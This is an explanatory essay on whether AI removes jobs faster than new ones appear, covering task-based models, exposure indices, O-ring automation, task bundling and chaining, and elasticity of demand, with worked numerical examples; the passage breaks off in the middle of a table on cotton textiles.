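# AI and Jobs: Whether Work Disappears Faster Than It Is Created, and Why Automating a Whole Job Is Hard

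## Jobs, tasks and what it means for work to disappear

Technological unemployment happens when machines take over people's work and those people cannot find other work soon enough. The worry is at least two centuries old. English artisans rioted when mills mechanised spinning and weaving, and reapers, tractors and combine harvesters later drove large numbers of Americans off farms. Both countries now have far more jobs than they did then, and many economists expect artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do work that used to require human thought, to follow the same course. Others doubt it, because AI can do many kinds of office work at once and may also do the new work that people would otherwise move into. The two sides disagree about whether AI will remove jobs faster than new ones appear.

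Most jobs can't be sorted neatly into those a machine can do and those it can't, though people on both sides of the debate often speak as if they could. A machine may take over most of the work in a job and leave the worker as necessary as before. A job may also disappear although no machine can do it, because customers have found another way to get what they wanted. Automating a job, in the strict sense, means having machines do every task in it well enough that the employer needs no person there. This is hard to achieve, and employers can often cut staff without it.

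### Why economists divide jobs into tasks

A task is one activity within a job, such as reading a scan or reconciling a bank statement. A job is a bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do.

Economists who studied technology and pay used to treat a new technology as a boost to one whole group of workers, usually the skilled. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2024) point out in *Tasks At Work*, a survey of the field, that in the standard models of this kind, technology that favours skilled workers still raises the real wages of everyone else. But in the United States the real wages of less educated workers stagnated or fell. The task approach can account for that, because a machine that takes over a task removes that part of the worker's job without making the worker better at it.

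The best-known early application, by Autor, Levy and Murnane in 2003, was to computers. Computers could cheaply do routine tasks, meaning those a programmer can reduce to step-by-step rules, and they helped people whose work was solving unfamiliar problems or handling complex communication. Many jobs contain both sorts of task, so the same computer could replace part of a person's work and make the rest more valuable.

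### From a capable machine to a lost job

An accountant's work shows how large the gap can be between what a machine can do and the loss of a job. The task list in *How do they match*, part of the US government's O*NET database of occupations, includes computing taxes, comparing budgeted with actual costs, writing up audit findings and recommending changes to management.

Whether AI can do one of these tasks depends on the technology. Software can sort a client's transactions into the right accounts even if no accountant has bought it.

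Whether a firm uses AI for the task is a business decision. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, model it as a risk-adjusted comparison of costs. The firm weighs an employee's pay, errors and absences against the price of the system and the likely cost of its mistakes, rule breaches and any damage to the firm's reputation. A system that is cheap to run can still cost more overall than an employee. Law also affects the decision, since in the United States any accountant who files a report with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, must be a licensed Certified Public Accountant.

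Once the firm has reassigned some of its tasks, the job changes but does not necessarily disappear. Xie and Choi surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized companies. According to MIT Sloan, the accountants who used AI moved about 8.5% of their time from data entry to work such as client communication and quality checks, and closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner. They also supported 55% more clients a week, but CFO Brew (2025) noted no significant difference in the number of unique clients, so the gain seems to be more in the amount of service each client received than in the number of clients. The accountants who used AI may also have been faster than their colleagues before they adopted it.

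A job is gone only when the employer stops paying anyone to do it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and Auditors* counts 1,579,800 jobs in the occupation in 2024 and projects 72,800 more by 2034, a rise of 5%. The Bureau expects software to take over data entry and to make advice and analysis a larger part of the work, without reducing overall demand. It made that projection in 2025 and assumed that technology would advance at its historical pace, so the projection is weak evidence that accountants are safe. But it is consistent to expect both that AI will do many of an occupation's tasks and that the occupation will grow.

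A firm can also cut a job without automating all of it. If AI lets each accountant handle a quarter more work and the firm wins no new clients, eight accountants can do the work of ten, so the firm can cut two jobs even though AI does only part of an accountant's work.

### What exposure measures

Most of the alarming percentages in the press concern exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. The best-known estimate comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They assessed whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could cut the time needed for each of 19,265 tasks from the O*NET database by at least half with no loss of quality, meaning that whoever received the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. They counted a task as directly exposed if the model alone could do this, and put it in a separate category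 if the model would need extra software.

About 15% of tasks in the US economy counted as exposed with the model alone, and between 47% and 56% with the extra software. The two headline figures, that about 80% of workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and about 19% have at least half, come from a middle measure that gives half weight to tasks that need extra software. In the version of *GPTs are GPTs* that appeared in *Science* in 2024, 1.8% of jobs have more than half their tasks affected by simple language models, and just over 46% do when the count includes current and likely future software. Most of the exposure in 2023 therefore depended on products that companies had yet to build or install.

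The ratings came from the researchers, from annotators experienced in judging the output of OpenAI's models, and from GPT-4. Few of the human raters had worked in the occupations they rated. On the broadest measure, the human raters marked 15 occupations as fully exposed and GPT-4 marked 86, including accountants and auditors. Their score of 100% is compatible with the projected 5% growth in their jobs because it measures the exposure of tasks rather than job losses.

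Full exposure means that AI could save a good deal of time on every task in a job, but a task that takes half as long still takes someone's time. Eloundou and colleagues' definition of exposure doesn't distinguish between helping workers and replacing them, and they made no prediction about when firms would adopt the technology. The measure also leaves out whether customers would buy more if the service became cheaper. An average across tasks also hides which tasks the rest of the job depends on. Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that two jobs with identical scores can have opposite outcomes. A management consultant with many interlocking tasks may gain from AI help, while a lorry driver whose job is mostly driving may lose the whole job to one invention. Imas also describes how Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, put a ranking of occupations online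 as a weekend project. It spread as a forecast of job losses, although a language model had only scored how digital each job was.

Even as a measure of what AI could do, exposure is unreliable. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) cites a systematic review in which different methods often reached contradictory conclusions. In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published its own exposure categories, which combine five sources by ranking occupations against one another. Such a ranking can show that typists are more exposed than roofers, but not whether employment in either occupation will fall, or by how much.

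Exposure scores may well show where change will come, but they do not show what kind of change it will be. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reported that employment in 18 occupations the Bureau had flagged as exposed fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while overall employment rose by 0.8%.

AI has also advanced a long way since 2023, when the raters had in mind a model that read and wrote text. By late 2026, AI systems read documents and images, search records, draft reports, keep routine books and operate other programs. AI agents, which carry out a series of steps towards a goal without a person prompting each one, can take a long piece of software work from a written request to tested code. Driverless lorries run commercially on a limited set of routes. Much of the extra software that the raters had to imagine now exists, so exposure in their sense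 is nearer to their upper figures than to their lower ones. People's use of AI has not caught up with what it can do. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) builds an index from how people configure agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and finds that the index tracks AI's capabilities more closely than it tracks existing use.

### Three effects on the demand for labour

Exposure describes single occupations. To draw conclusions about the whole economy, economists need an account of what happens after machines take over a task. The most widely used account, from Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), distinguishes three effects.

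The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labour when machines take over tasks that people did. The productivity effect is the rise in demand when cheaper production raises output and spending, which creates more work in the tasks people still do. The reinstatement effect is the rise in demand when new tasks appear that people do better or more cheaply than machines. For example, computers replaced some clerks but created work for database designers and security specialists. Economists say people have a comparative advantage in such tasks, meaning that people give up less other output by doing them than machines would, even if machines could do them better.

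Acemoglu and Restrepo track the demand for labour through the wage bill, the total that employers pay their workers. The wage bill equals value added (what an industry earns after paying its suppliers) multiplied by labour's share of value added. Suppose an industry has value added of $100 million and a labour share of 60%, so it pays $60 million in wages. AI then takes over tasks that earned workers a tenth of that pay, and the labour share drops to 54%. With nothing else changed, the wage bill falls to $54 million, a displacement effect of minus $6 million. Cheaper production then raises value added by 5%, to $105 million. Labour's 54% share is now $56.7 million, so the productivity effect is plus $2.7 million. Finally, new tasks for workers raise the labour share to 57%. The wage bill becomes $59.85 million, a reinstatement effect of plus $3.15 million. Together, the three effects reduce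 the wage bill by $0.15 million.

The outcome depends heavily on how much value added grows. With the same displacement and the same new tasks, the sums in millions of dollars are:

| Rise in value added | Displacement | Productivity | Reinstatement | Net change in wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −6.00 | +0.54 | +3.03 | −2.43 |
| 5% | −6.00 | +2.70 | +3.15 | −0.15 |
| 10% | −6.00 | +5.40 | +3.30 | +2.70 |

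Without any new tasks, value added would have to grow by 11.1% to keep the wage bill at $60 million. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that the technologies most dangerous to workers are the "so-so" ones, which are good enough to replace people but not to make production much cheaper. Their example is automated customer service.

An industry's total wage bill can rise while its number of jobs falls. The industry in the table began with 1,000 workers at an average wage of $60,000. In the bottom row, its wage bill is $62.7 million, enough for 1,045 workers at the old wage but only 995 if pay rises by 5%.

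The framework does not guarantee that displacement and reinstatement will balance. In the United States the two roughly cancelled out for four decades after the Second World War, but displacement has exceeded reinstatement since. The model also assumes that people outperform machines at the newest tasks. That was a reasonably safe assumption for looms and tractors, but whether it holds for AI is one of the two camps' main disagreements.

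### What "faster" means

Gross job change counts the jobs employers destroy and the jobs they create separately, and net change is the difference. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026), private US employers cut 7.29 million jobs between December 2025 and March 2026 at workplaces that shrank or closed, and added 7.38 million at workplaces that grew or opened. Each figure is about 5.5% of private employment, but the net gain was only 88,000 jobs.

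AI can destroy a million jobs while total employment grows, because the net change depends on both job losses and job creation. In the quarter to June 2025, employers created 7.6 million jobs, more than in early 2026, but employment still fell by 295,000 because they cut 7.9 million. The net change is also small relative to gross losses. If AI had removed an extra 200,000 jobs in early 2026, gross losses would have risen by less than 3%, but a net gain of 88,000 would have become a net loss of 112,000.

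Employment can also fall without a rise in job losses if fewer jobs are created. An economy that destroys 10 million jobs a year and creates 11 million gains a million jobs a year. If creation drops to 9 million, it loses a million a year, and layoff figures alone won't show the decline. Timing matters too. If jobs disappear this year and replacements take ten years to appear, employment is lower in the meantime, as pessimists predict.

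Official forecasts are less useful than they look for judging whether work will disappear faster than it is created. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) projects that office and administrative occupations will lose 752,100 jobs between 2025 and 2035, while the economy as a whole gains 5.9 million. The first number reflects a judgement about automation, but the Bureau assumes full employment in 2035 when it calculates the total, so its method could not produce a general shortage of jobs even if one were coming.

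Gross figures also miss some changes, because they record only the change in each workplace's headcount. If an office replaces ten clerks with ten programmers, they show no jobs lost or created. They do not record why a job disappeared either. Two questions therefore need separate answers. The first is how people lose jobs to a technology: machines may do the whole job, fewer people with better tools may meet the demand, or the job may no longer be necessary. The second is whether jobs disappear faster than new ones are created, and for how long.

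## Why a machine that does most of a job does not replace the worker

Employers can rarely buy a machine that does a whole job. The machines available do some of its tasks well, others passably and a few not at all. In many jobs, one badly done task lowers the value of all the others, so the person who still does the last few tasks matters more to the firm than their share of the work would suggest. If the tasks were independent, a machine that did nine tenths of the work would let a firm with steady sales keep only a tenth of its staff, and exposure scores would be a fair guide to job losses.

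### One bad task spoils the rest

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, but it exploded in 1986 because one kind, the rubber O-rings that sealed its booster joints, malfunctioned in the cold weather at launch. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, argued that much ordinary production works the same way. A company with excellent design, manufacturing and accounting can still fail because of bad marketing.

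In O-ring production, the qualities of all the tasks multiply. Kremer defined a worker's quality at a task as the average share of the product's full value that remains after that worker does it. A worker with a quality of 0.95 might do the task perfectly 19 times in 20 and ruin the product the other time. Ten tasks at 0.95 give a product worth about 60% of its full value, and ten at 0.99 give about 90%. If one of the ten then drops from 0.99 to 0.5, the product is worth about 46%, roughly half as much. Adding workers can't make up for low quality in this kind of production, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one.

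Kremer used the idea to explain why wages differ so much between rich and poor countries, and why highly skilled people tend to work together. A firm whose other workers are excellent gains the most from hiring one more excellent person, so it offers the highest pay. Likewise, if software does nine of a job's ten tasks very well, the firm gains more than it used to from a person who does the tenth very well.

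### Ten tasks and one worker

In Kremer's model, a different worker does each task. In Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* (2026), one worker has all the tasks and a fixed amount of time to divide among them. Imas works through a simple version of their model, in which output is the product of the qualities of all the tasks. When the worker does a task, its quality is proportional to the time they spend on it. When a machine does it, the quality is fixed and the task takes none of the worker's time.

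Suppose a job consists of ten equal tasks, a worker has ten hours, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. Output is the product of the ten qualities. Without machines, each task gets one hour, so every quality is 1 and output is 1. If a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend 1.11 hours on each of the other nine, which raises their quality to 1.11. This rise in quality is the focus effect. The nine qualities now multiply to 2.58, so output falls below its old level only if the machine's quality is below 1/2.58, or 0.39.

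With five of the ten tasks automated, the worker spends two hours on each of the other five, and their qualities multiply to 32. The machine then needs a quality of 0.50 on each of its tasks to match the old output, because five tasks at 0.50 multiply to 1/32. With nine automated, the worker spends all ten hours on the last task and reaches a quality of 10, so the machine needs about 0.77 on each of its tasks. With all ten automated, the worker has no remaining task to improve, and the machine needs 1.00. In general, when k of n tasks are automated, the machine's quality must be at least ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k) of the worker's original quality to match the old output.

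The table adds two further sums from the same model. All the qualities are relative to the worker's original 1.

| Tasks automated | Machine quality that matches the all-human job | Machine quality needed on the latest task to avoid a fall in output | Output if the machine's quality is 1 on every automated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 32 |
| 6 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 39 |
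| 7 | 0.60 | 1.05 | 37 |
| 9 | 0.77 | 2.50 | 10 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 1 |

Once a firm has automated nine of a job's ten tasks, its worker gives ten hours to the tenth and does it ten times as well as before. To take over that task without loss, a machine must be ten times as good at it as the worker originally was. A machine that only equals the original worker at every task could do the whole job as well as it was done before any automation, but the firm gets the most output by automating six tasks and leaving four to a person.

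The model also explains why firms may do nothing for a long time and then automate many tasks at once. Suppose the machine's quality is 1 and renting it costs two units of output for each task. Automating one task raises output from 1 to 2.6, a gain of 1.6, which doesn't cover the rent. Automating six raises output to 39, a gain of 38 for a rent of 12, so the firm goes straight from no automation to six tasks. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may have to adopt automation in bundles even when the machines improve smoothly. They also find that labour income can rise under partial automation. Exposure indices add up the risk task by task, so they will overstate job losses wherever tasks depend on one another like this.

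### What the numbers rest on

A rise in output from 1 to 39 looks suspicious. It comes from assuming that quality grows in proportion to time, without limit, which is true of few tasks. A proofreader who spends ten hours on a page instead of one does not find ten times as many errors.

Kremer's measure of quality has a ceiling, because a product cannot keep more than 100% of its full value, and this makes the focus effect considerably smaller. Suppose the worker and the machine can each do any of ten tasks at a quality of 0.90. If the worker does all ten, output is 0.349. If the machine does nine, the worker can at best do the tenth perfectly, which raises output to 0.387. If the machine does the tenth as well, output returns to 0.349. The worker now adds a tenth of the firm's sales, compared with nine tenths without the ceiling, and the firm will let the worker go if the wage bill for the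 post exceeds that tenth. To match the worker on the last task, the machine needs a quality 1.11 times 0.90, instead of ten times.

The break-even figures also leave out the worker's pay and the price of the machine. A cheap enough machine can replace a worker even if it does the work worse. The figures assume that better work is worth proportionately more, but customers may not want a product ten times as good, or ten times as many of them. The number of these more productive workers a firm needs depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls, which is called the elasticity of demand.

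The exact thresholds therefore deserve little weight. Under more realistic assumptions, a machine can still raise output even if it is somewhat worse than a person at the tasks it takes over, and the last human task is still harder to automate without loss than the first. Experiments are needed to show whether people do the remaining tasks better when a machine takes over the others.

### What happened at the checkout

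A Singapore supermarket group ran something close to the right test, described in *Automation Enables Specialization* (Gong and Png, 2023). Its cashiers used to scan and pack each customer's shopping and then collect the payment. At the newer counters they only scan and pack, and the customer pays at a machine. Gong and Png used four stores that had both, and arranged for managers to rotate cashiers daily between the two kinds of counter. Their data cover 38 cashiers and about 152,000 transactions.

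The same cashiers scanned 10.9% faster when they did not have to take payments. The machine did none of the scanning, so the gain is the focus effect or something very like it. Slower cashiers gained more. At the old counters, a cashier who scanned 1% faster also took about 0.66% longer to handle the payment, which suggests that the two tasks competed for the same effort.

Gong and Png calculated that taking payment away raises a cashier's pace from 1.52 to 1.88 customers a minute, and that the faster scanning raises it further, to 2.11. The gain from focusing on scanning was therefore over 60% as large as the gain from the automation itself. The measured rise in customers served per counter hour was smaller than calculated, at around 21%.

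The result has some weaknesses. Before the researchers controlled for differences between cashiers and stores, the gain was 6% and not statistically significant. The company would not release data on its customers, so the researchers could not rule out that slower shoppers preferred the old counters, although the contents of the baskets gave little sign of it. The experiment found that cashiers worked faster but did not measure whether they made fewer mistakes, which is closer to quality in the O-ring model.

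It also shows that a focus effect doesn't protect the number of jobs. Cashiers at the new counters served about as many customers per shift as before, but spent 103 minutes at the counter instead of 128. The stores used the spare time for packing at other counters and filling shelves. The company had struggled to recruit since the government tightened its rules on foreign workers. A chain with plenty of applicants and no shelves to fill might have cut shifts.

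### Strong and weak bundles

In the O-ring model, one person does whatever tasks remain after automation. A firm could instead split the job, automate some of the tasks and give the rest to lower-paid workers or to fewer people. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, argue that the cost of splitting a job matters as much as which tasks AI can do. In their model, a job has two tasks, and AI can either help one person do both or do one task alone while a person does the other.

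A job is a weak bundle of tasks when the tasks are cheap to separate. AI then takes over one task and the job narrows, and workers lose out if demand is inelastic enough, meaning that customers buy little more when the price falls. In a strong bundle, where separating the tasks is costly, AI improves the work, but the worker stays in the job and keeps their share of what the customer pays.

Garicano's *The task is not the job*, in Silicon Continent, gives three reasons why the tasks in a job stay bundled together. First, a firm that can't predict which tasks a customer will need can't send each to the right worker or machine beforehand, and constant handovers are expensive. Second, doing some tasks makes a person better at others. Third, when a machine drafts something and a person signs it, nobody can clearly divide the responsibility for a mistake, and banks, regulators and clients want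 someone to hold responsible.

Radiologists are the usual example of a strong bundle. A radiologist who has talked to the patient and read the clinical record interprets the scan better than one who sees only the image, so a hospital would get worse interpretations if it separated reading scans from the rest of the job. Imas counts more than 870 radiology AI tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, and says they help with routine pattern recognition while radiologists concentrate on difficult cases and on patients.

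This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because licensing rules and hospital caution would also keep radiologists in their jobs. If spillovers protect the job, the first radiologists to be replaced should be those who read scans remotely for many hospitals and never meet a patient. Hospitals could also change which tasks they bundle together. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, describes two ways a hospital could reorganise once AI reads images. One clinician could both consult with other doctors and oversee the AI model, or a senior clinician could handle the consultations while the hospital hires a specialist to oversee the model. The first arrangement suits generalists, and the second suits people who are very good at one thing.

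Accounting is a better comparison because it includes both a strong and a weak bundle. An accountant works out how tax law applies to a particular client, signs the audit that the bank and the regulator rely on, and is legally responsible for it. A bookkeeping clerk records transactions and reconciles ledgers, which a firm can hand to software without changing much else. Silicon Continent cites a 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne that put the probability of automation for accountants and auditors at 94%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics nonetheless expects that occupation to grow, but projects a 6% fall by 2034 for bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks.

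The contrast is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is not an independent test, because both projections rest on the Bureau's judgement about what software will take over. Over the past decade, though, accountants have remained numerous and well paid despite that 94%.

The evidence on clerks is firmer, because computers have been taking over their routine tasks for decades. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks and finds that the same kind of computerisation had opposite effects on their pay and employment. Software took over the simple part of the accounting clerk's work and left the exceptions and the problem-solving, so fewer people qualified for the job and those who did could earn more. It took over the expert part of the inventory clerk's work, so the job became easier to enter and paid less. The people who remain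 in a weak bundle may therefore do well or badly, depending on whether the machine took the easy tasks or the expert ones.

In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026), a strongly bundled job can survive automation while the less expert job that used to include the automated task disappears. For example, an accountant whose software keeps the books no longer has a reason to pass them to a clerk. The accountant's job is safe, but looking only at that job misses the clerk's loss.

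Even when a job survives automation, some of its workers may have to leave it. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, estimated how skills vary between workers and simulated what happens when language models take over information-processing tasks. In the simulation, the office and administrative workers who were best at those tasks move to other occupations and lose pay. Those who are better with customers or at coordination stay and gain, because they spend more of the day on what they do well. People who had avoided these jobs because they were poor at the paperwork move in and gain the most. The model holds the price of each occupation's output fixed, so it does not predict how many jobs there will be.

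Customer service work is unpredictable. A call that starts as a routine question about a bug may turn into a dispute over the whole account. Garicano's co-author Yanhui Wu spent time at a leading customer-service firm in Hangzhou that had used its own specialised AI model for two years. The firm still needed human agents to notice what customers left unsaid and to prevent the kind of exchange that ends up on social media. A senior manager said "the coordination cost would be too high" if AI took the routine calls and people took the delicate ones. This is the view of one manager at one firm, and much depends on how good its model was.

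The three things that keep tasks bundled in one job will probably not last equally long as AI improves. Unpredictable demand protects a worker only while the machine fails at some of what may come up. Once it can also handle the delicate calls, no handover is needed. Spillovers have the same weakness, since an AI system that reads the patient's record along with the scan gets much of the benefit that the radiologist gets. The need for someone to take the blame doesn't depend on what the machine can do, but an audit needs only one person's signature, and one accountant with good software can sign many more audits than before.

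### Chains of steps

In the ten-task example, the machine's work takes none of the worker's time, but in practice someone usually has to check it. In the model in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), this checking changes which tasks stay with people.

Demirer and colleagues divide work into an ordered sequence of steps, which are roughly the tasks of other economic models. A data scientist, for example, defines a business question, finds the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. If AI does only the draft, a person checks the draft. If AI finds the data, runs the analysis and writes the draft in one go, the person still checks only the draft. Demirer and colleagues call this run of steps an AI chain. Each added step makes it more likely that something goes wrong and the AI has to start again, but the worker doesn't have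 to stop to check that step or do it by hand.

This can hand AI a step that a person does better. Their example has three steps in a row:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | Chance that AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Middle | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| After | 8 | 4 | 90% |

Taken alone, the middle step is clearly faster by hand. AI gets it right three times in ten, so the worker would spend 3.5/0.3, or 11.7 minutes, on checking, compared with 6 minutes doing it by hand. The step before it is also slightly faster by hand. Giving each step to whoever does it faster takes 25 + 6 + 4.4, or 35.4 minutes. But if AI does all three steps and the worker checks only the end result, the whole chain succeeds 26% of the time. The worker then needs 3.9 attempts on average, at 4 minutes each, for a total of 15.6 minutes.

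The saving depends on the generous assumption that a four-minute review of the final output reveals any mistake made along the way, but a well-written report can hide bad data. The model also treats each new attempt as independent, although an AI system that misunderstood the request once may well do so again. Where a hidden error is costly, firms will want checks between steps, which break the chain of automated work.

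The order of the steps matters as well as their number. Demirer and colleagues take a workflow with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. When the good and bad steps alternate, a person would have to check each AI step separately, so AI saves no time and people do all four steps in 28 minutes. When the two good steps are next to each other, one check can cover both, so AI does them and the total falls to 24.2 minutes. An exposure score would be the same for both workflows. An earlier version of the paper compares a lecturer with a tutor. The lecturer's research, slides and examples form one block of preparation that AI can take over, while the tutor mixes the same activities with constant back-and-forth with a student.

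The data partly support this. The researchers combined exposure ratings with records of what people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude for, and looked at the order of tasks within occupations. The tasks that people hand to AI come in runs averaging 1.45 tasks, longer than chance would produce but still short. Among comparable tasks, a task is about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to go to AI if the task right next to it does. Tasks two places away make no reliable difference.

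The results on the effect of scattered steps are mixed. The effect appeared in 525 business processes whose order practitioners had written down, but not reliably in 872 occupations whose order the researchers had to get from a language model. All these results are associations from data on AI use gathered by 2025. AI agents now carry out much longer sequences on their own, so typical chains have probably lengthened.

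The chain model is less reassuring for workers than the O-ring model alone. It implies that a machine may take over a task that people do better, simply because of where the task falls in the day's work. In the model, part of the remaining job also becomes checking, which may take less skill than the work it replaces.

### Valuable until the last task falls

A reader commenting on Imas's essay drew the uncomfortable conclusion that O-ring workers will be "more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not". The model that explains why partial automation helps workers also seems to imply that they will lose that value abruptly.

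In the ten-task example, suppose machines do nine tasks and all machines improve together. Let x be their quality relative to the worker's original 1. With the worker on the last task, output is 10 times x to the ninth power. With a machine there too, it is x to the tenth power. The worker therefore adds x⁹ × (10 − x). Each improvement in the machines makes the worker more valuable to the firm until x reaches 9. That value then falls, reaching zero at x = 10. In this model the worker's value peaks shortly before the job disappears, so a worker could not tell from rising pay that the job was about to end.

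Something similar happens across the economy as a whole. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), a job remains in human hands as long as machines cannot do at least one of its core tasks. If AI can do a given share of all tasks, and each job's tasks are a random draw from them, the chance that it can do every task in a job is that share multiplied by itself once for each task. For jobs with ten core tasks:

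| Share of all tasks AI can do | Share of ten-task jobs it can do completely |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

In the table, hardly any jobs disappear through most of AI's improvement, and then most disappear within a small further advance. The curve for the whole economy should be less steep, because real jobs are not random draws of tasks. A payroll clerk's tasks resemble one another far more than a hotel manager's do, so some whole jobs will be automated early and others late. Chains of tasks, however, make the curve steeper. Demirer and colleagues find that better AI may change little until it crosses a threshold, at which point the firm reorganises several steps together. Tutoring, whose tasks are interleaved, may stay with people until an AI tutor can do all of it.

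The most obvious flaw in the ten-task example is that it has no ceiling on quality, but adding one does not help the optimists. With a ceiling, the worker's value never rises as high, but the firm also loses less by replacing them, so replacement comes earlier and with a lower-quality machine. Gans himself accepts that the effect on wages becomes hard to predict once full automation is a credible prospect, because the worker's contribution may rise while the firm's alternative to the worker improves.

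The last task left to a worker is often one where skill isn't the obstacle to automation. Managers decide who loses when departments want the same money, and settle questions that no contract foresaw. According to Silicon Continent, people accept such decisions partly because the person who made them can be sued, sacked or publicly blamed, and no comparable institutions exist for AI. Better models alone do not remove this barrier, but legislators and courts could, and Garicano agrees that AI could in principle acquire the standing to make such decisions. The barrier also protects the manager's role more than the number of managers. If each manager can oversee the work that used to occupy five teams, the firm still needs managers, but it may need far fewer.

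The O-ring model accurately describes the stage in which machines do part of a job, and it gives a sound reason to distrust forecasts that count exposed tasks and subtract them from employment. But it gives no reason to expect the last task to stay with people. That claim needs a separate argument, based on the law, customer preferences or some lasting limit on machines, and predictions of such limits have often been wrong since 2023. Rising pay in a partly automated occupation is consistent with both the hopeful and the gloomy forecast, so it doesn't show which is right.

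The number of tasks left to automate, and how much they differ from what AI already does, are better guides than pay to how close a job is to full automation. By that measure, most occupations still have some way to go. Freund and Mann sorted the tasks in the O*NET database into 38 kinds and used a language model to estimate how workers divide their time between them. A single kind took up more than half the working day in only 2% of occupations. But occupations vary greatly in size, and lorry driving, one of the narrowest, employs roughly three million Americans by Imas's count.

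## When cheaper work means more jobs and when it means fewer

Until machines can do every task in a job, they raise the output of the people who still hold it. Each unit of output then takes less labour, so the occupation shrinks unless customers buy more. How much more they buy when the price falls depends on the elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 1.5, a 1% fall in price raises the quantity bought by 1.5%. Demand is elastic above one and inelastic below one.

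### The elasticity rule

Imas gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. Suppose each worker becomes able to make ten. If customers still want only ten calculators a day, one worker can make them all and the other nine lose their jobs. If a lower price attracts enough new customers to push demand above 100 a day, the firm hires more workers.

Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, calculates how much sales must grow to keep employment from falling. Suppose output per worker rises by a factor of A, and competition cuts the price to 1/A of its old level. If the elasticity of demand, ε, is constant, customers buy A^ε times as much. The number of workers needed is the quantity sold divided by output per worker, so employment is multiplied by A^ε/A, or A^(ε − 1). In the table, each industry starts with 100 workers who sell 100 units.

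| Elasticity of demand | Units sold after productivity doubles | Workers after productivity doubles | Workers after productivity rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 | 71 | 32 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 283 | 141 | 316 |

The dividing line is a demand elasticity of one because the price equals the labour cost of a unit, so everything customers spend on the product becomes wages. If the price halves and customers buy exactly twice as much, they spend the same total and pay for the same number of workers. If they buy more than twice as much, spending and employment both rise.

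Faster progress makes the effect on jobs larger but doesn't change its direction. If demand for accounting were elastic and people still had to do part of the work, an AI system that made accountants ten times as productive would create more accounting jobs than one that doubled their output. So we can't predict job losses from a large productivity gain without knowing how elastic demand is.

When the elasticity is above one, the result is called the Jevons effect, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal. They made coal worth burning for many new purposes, and the extra uses outweighed the savings. Imas applies the same logic to labour, and people often cite bank tellers, whose numbers grew for years after cash machines arrived. But commentators also use the term loosely for any growth in output, whereas the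 Jevons effect for labour requires output to grow by more than output per worker. In the first row of the table, customers buy 41% more, but the industry still loses 29% of its jobs.

### What the rule takes for granted

The rule assumes that the whole saving reaches customers as a lower price. Suppose labour is only half the cost of a product, and the rest goes on materials, premises and software. Doubling output per worker then cuts the price by a quarter. At an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy 1.54 times as much, and the industry needs 77 workers instead of 141. Keeping all 100 would require an elasticity of about 2.4. The result is the same if labour is the entire cost and firms keep half of the saving as profit. Elasticity must therefore be at least one to save the jobs, unless other costs fall too.

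The rule also assumes that wages, incomes, population and the prices of rival products stay constant. It describes one industry, so it doesn't count the work created when customers spend the money they save on something else. And it applies only while people still do part of the work. Once machines do all of it, extra sales create no jobs in that occupation, however elastic demand is. Papanikolaou (2025), in *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”*, contrasts automatic switching, which replaced telephone operators in all their tasks, with a tool that does only one of an economist's tasks, filing expenses. In research he summarises, occupations lost jobs when AI affected their tasks broadly, but lost far fewer when it affected only a few tasks, because workers could move their time to the others.

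Bessen found only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. In the others, demand could still affect the number of jobs.

### Cloth, steel and cars

The elasticity of demand for a product can change greatly as the product gets cheaper. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so the mills hired more workers. As mechanisation continued, the industry later shed most of its workers. Between 1958 and 2011, the number of production workers fell from more than 300,000 to 16,000 in US broadwoven textiles and from more than 500,000 to 100,000 in primary steel.

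Bessen estimated the elasticity of demand for three industries at the start and end of his data. Subtracting one from each estimate gives the percentage change in jobs for each 1% rise in output per worker.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Change in jobs per 1% rise in productivity | Late elasticity | Change in jobs per 1% rise in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.13 (1810) | +1.13% | 0.02 (1995) | −0.98% |
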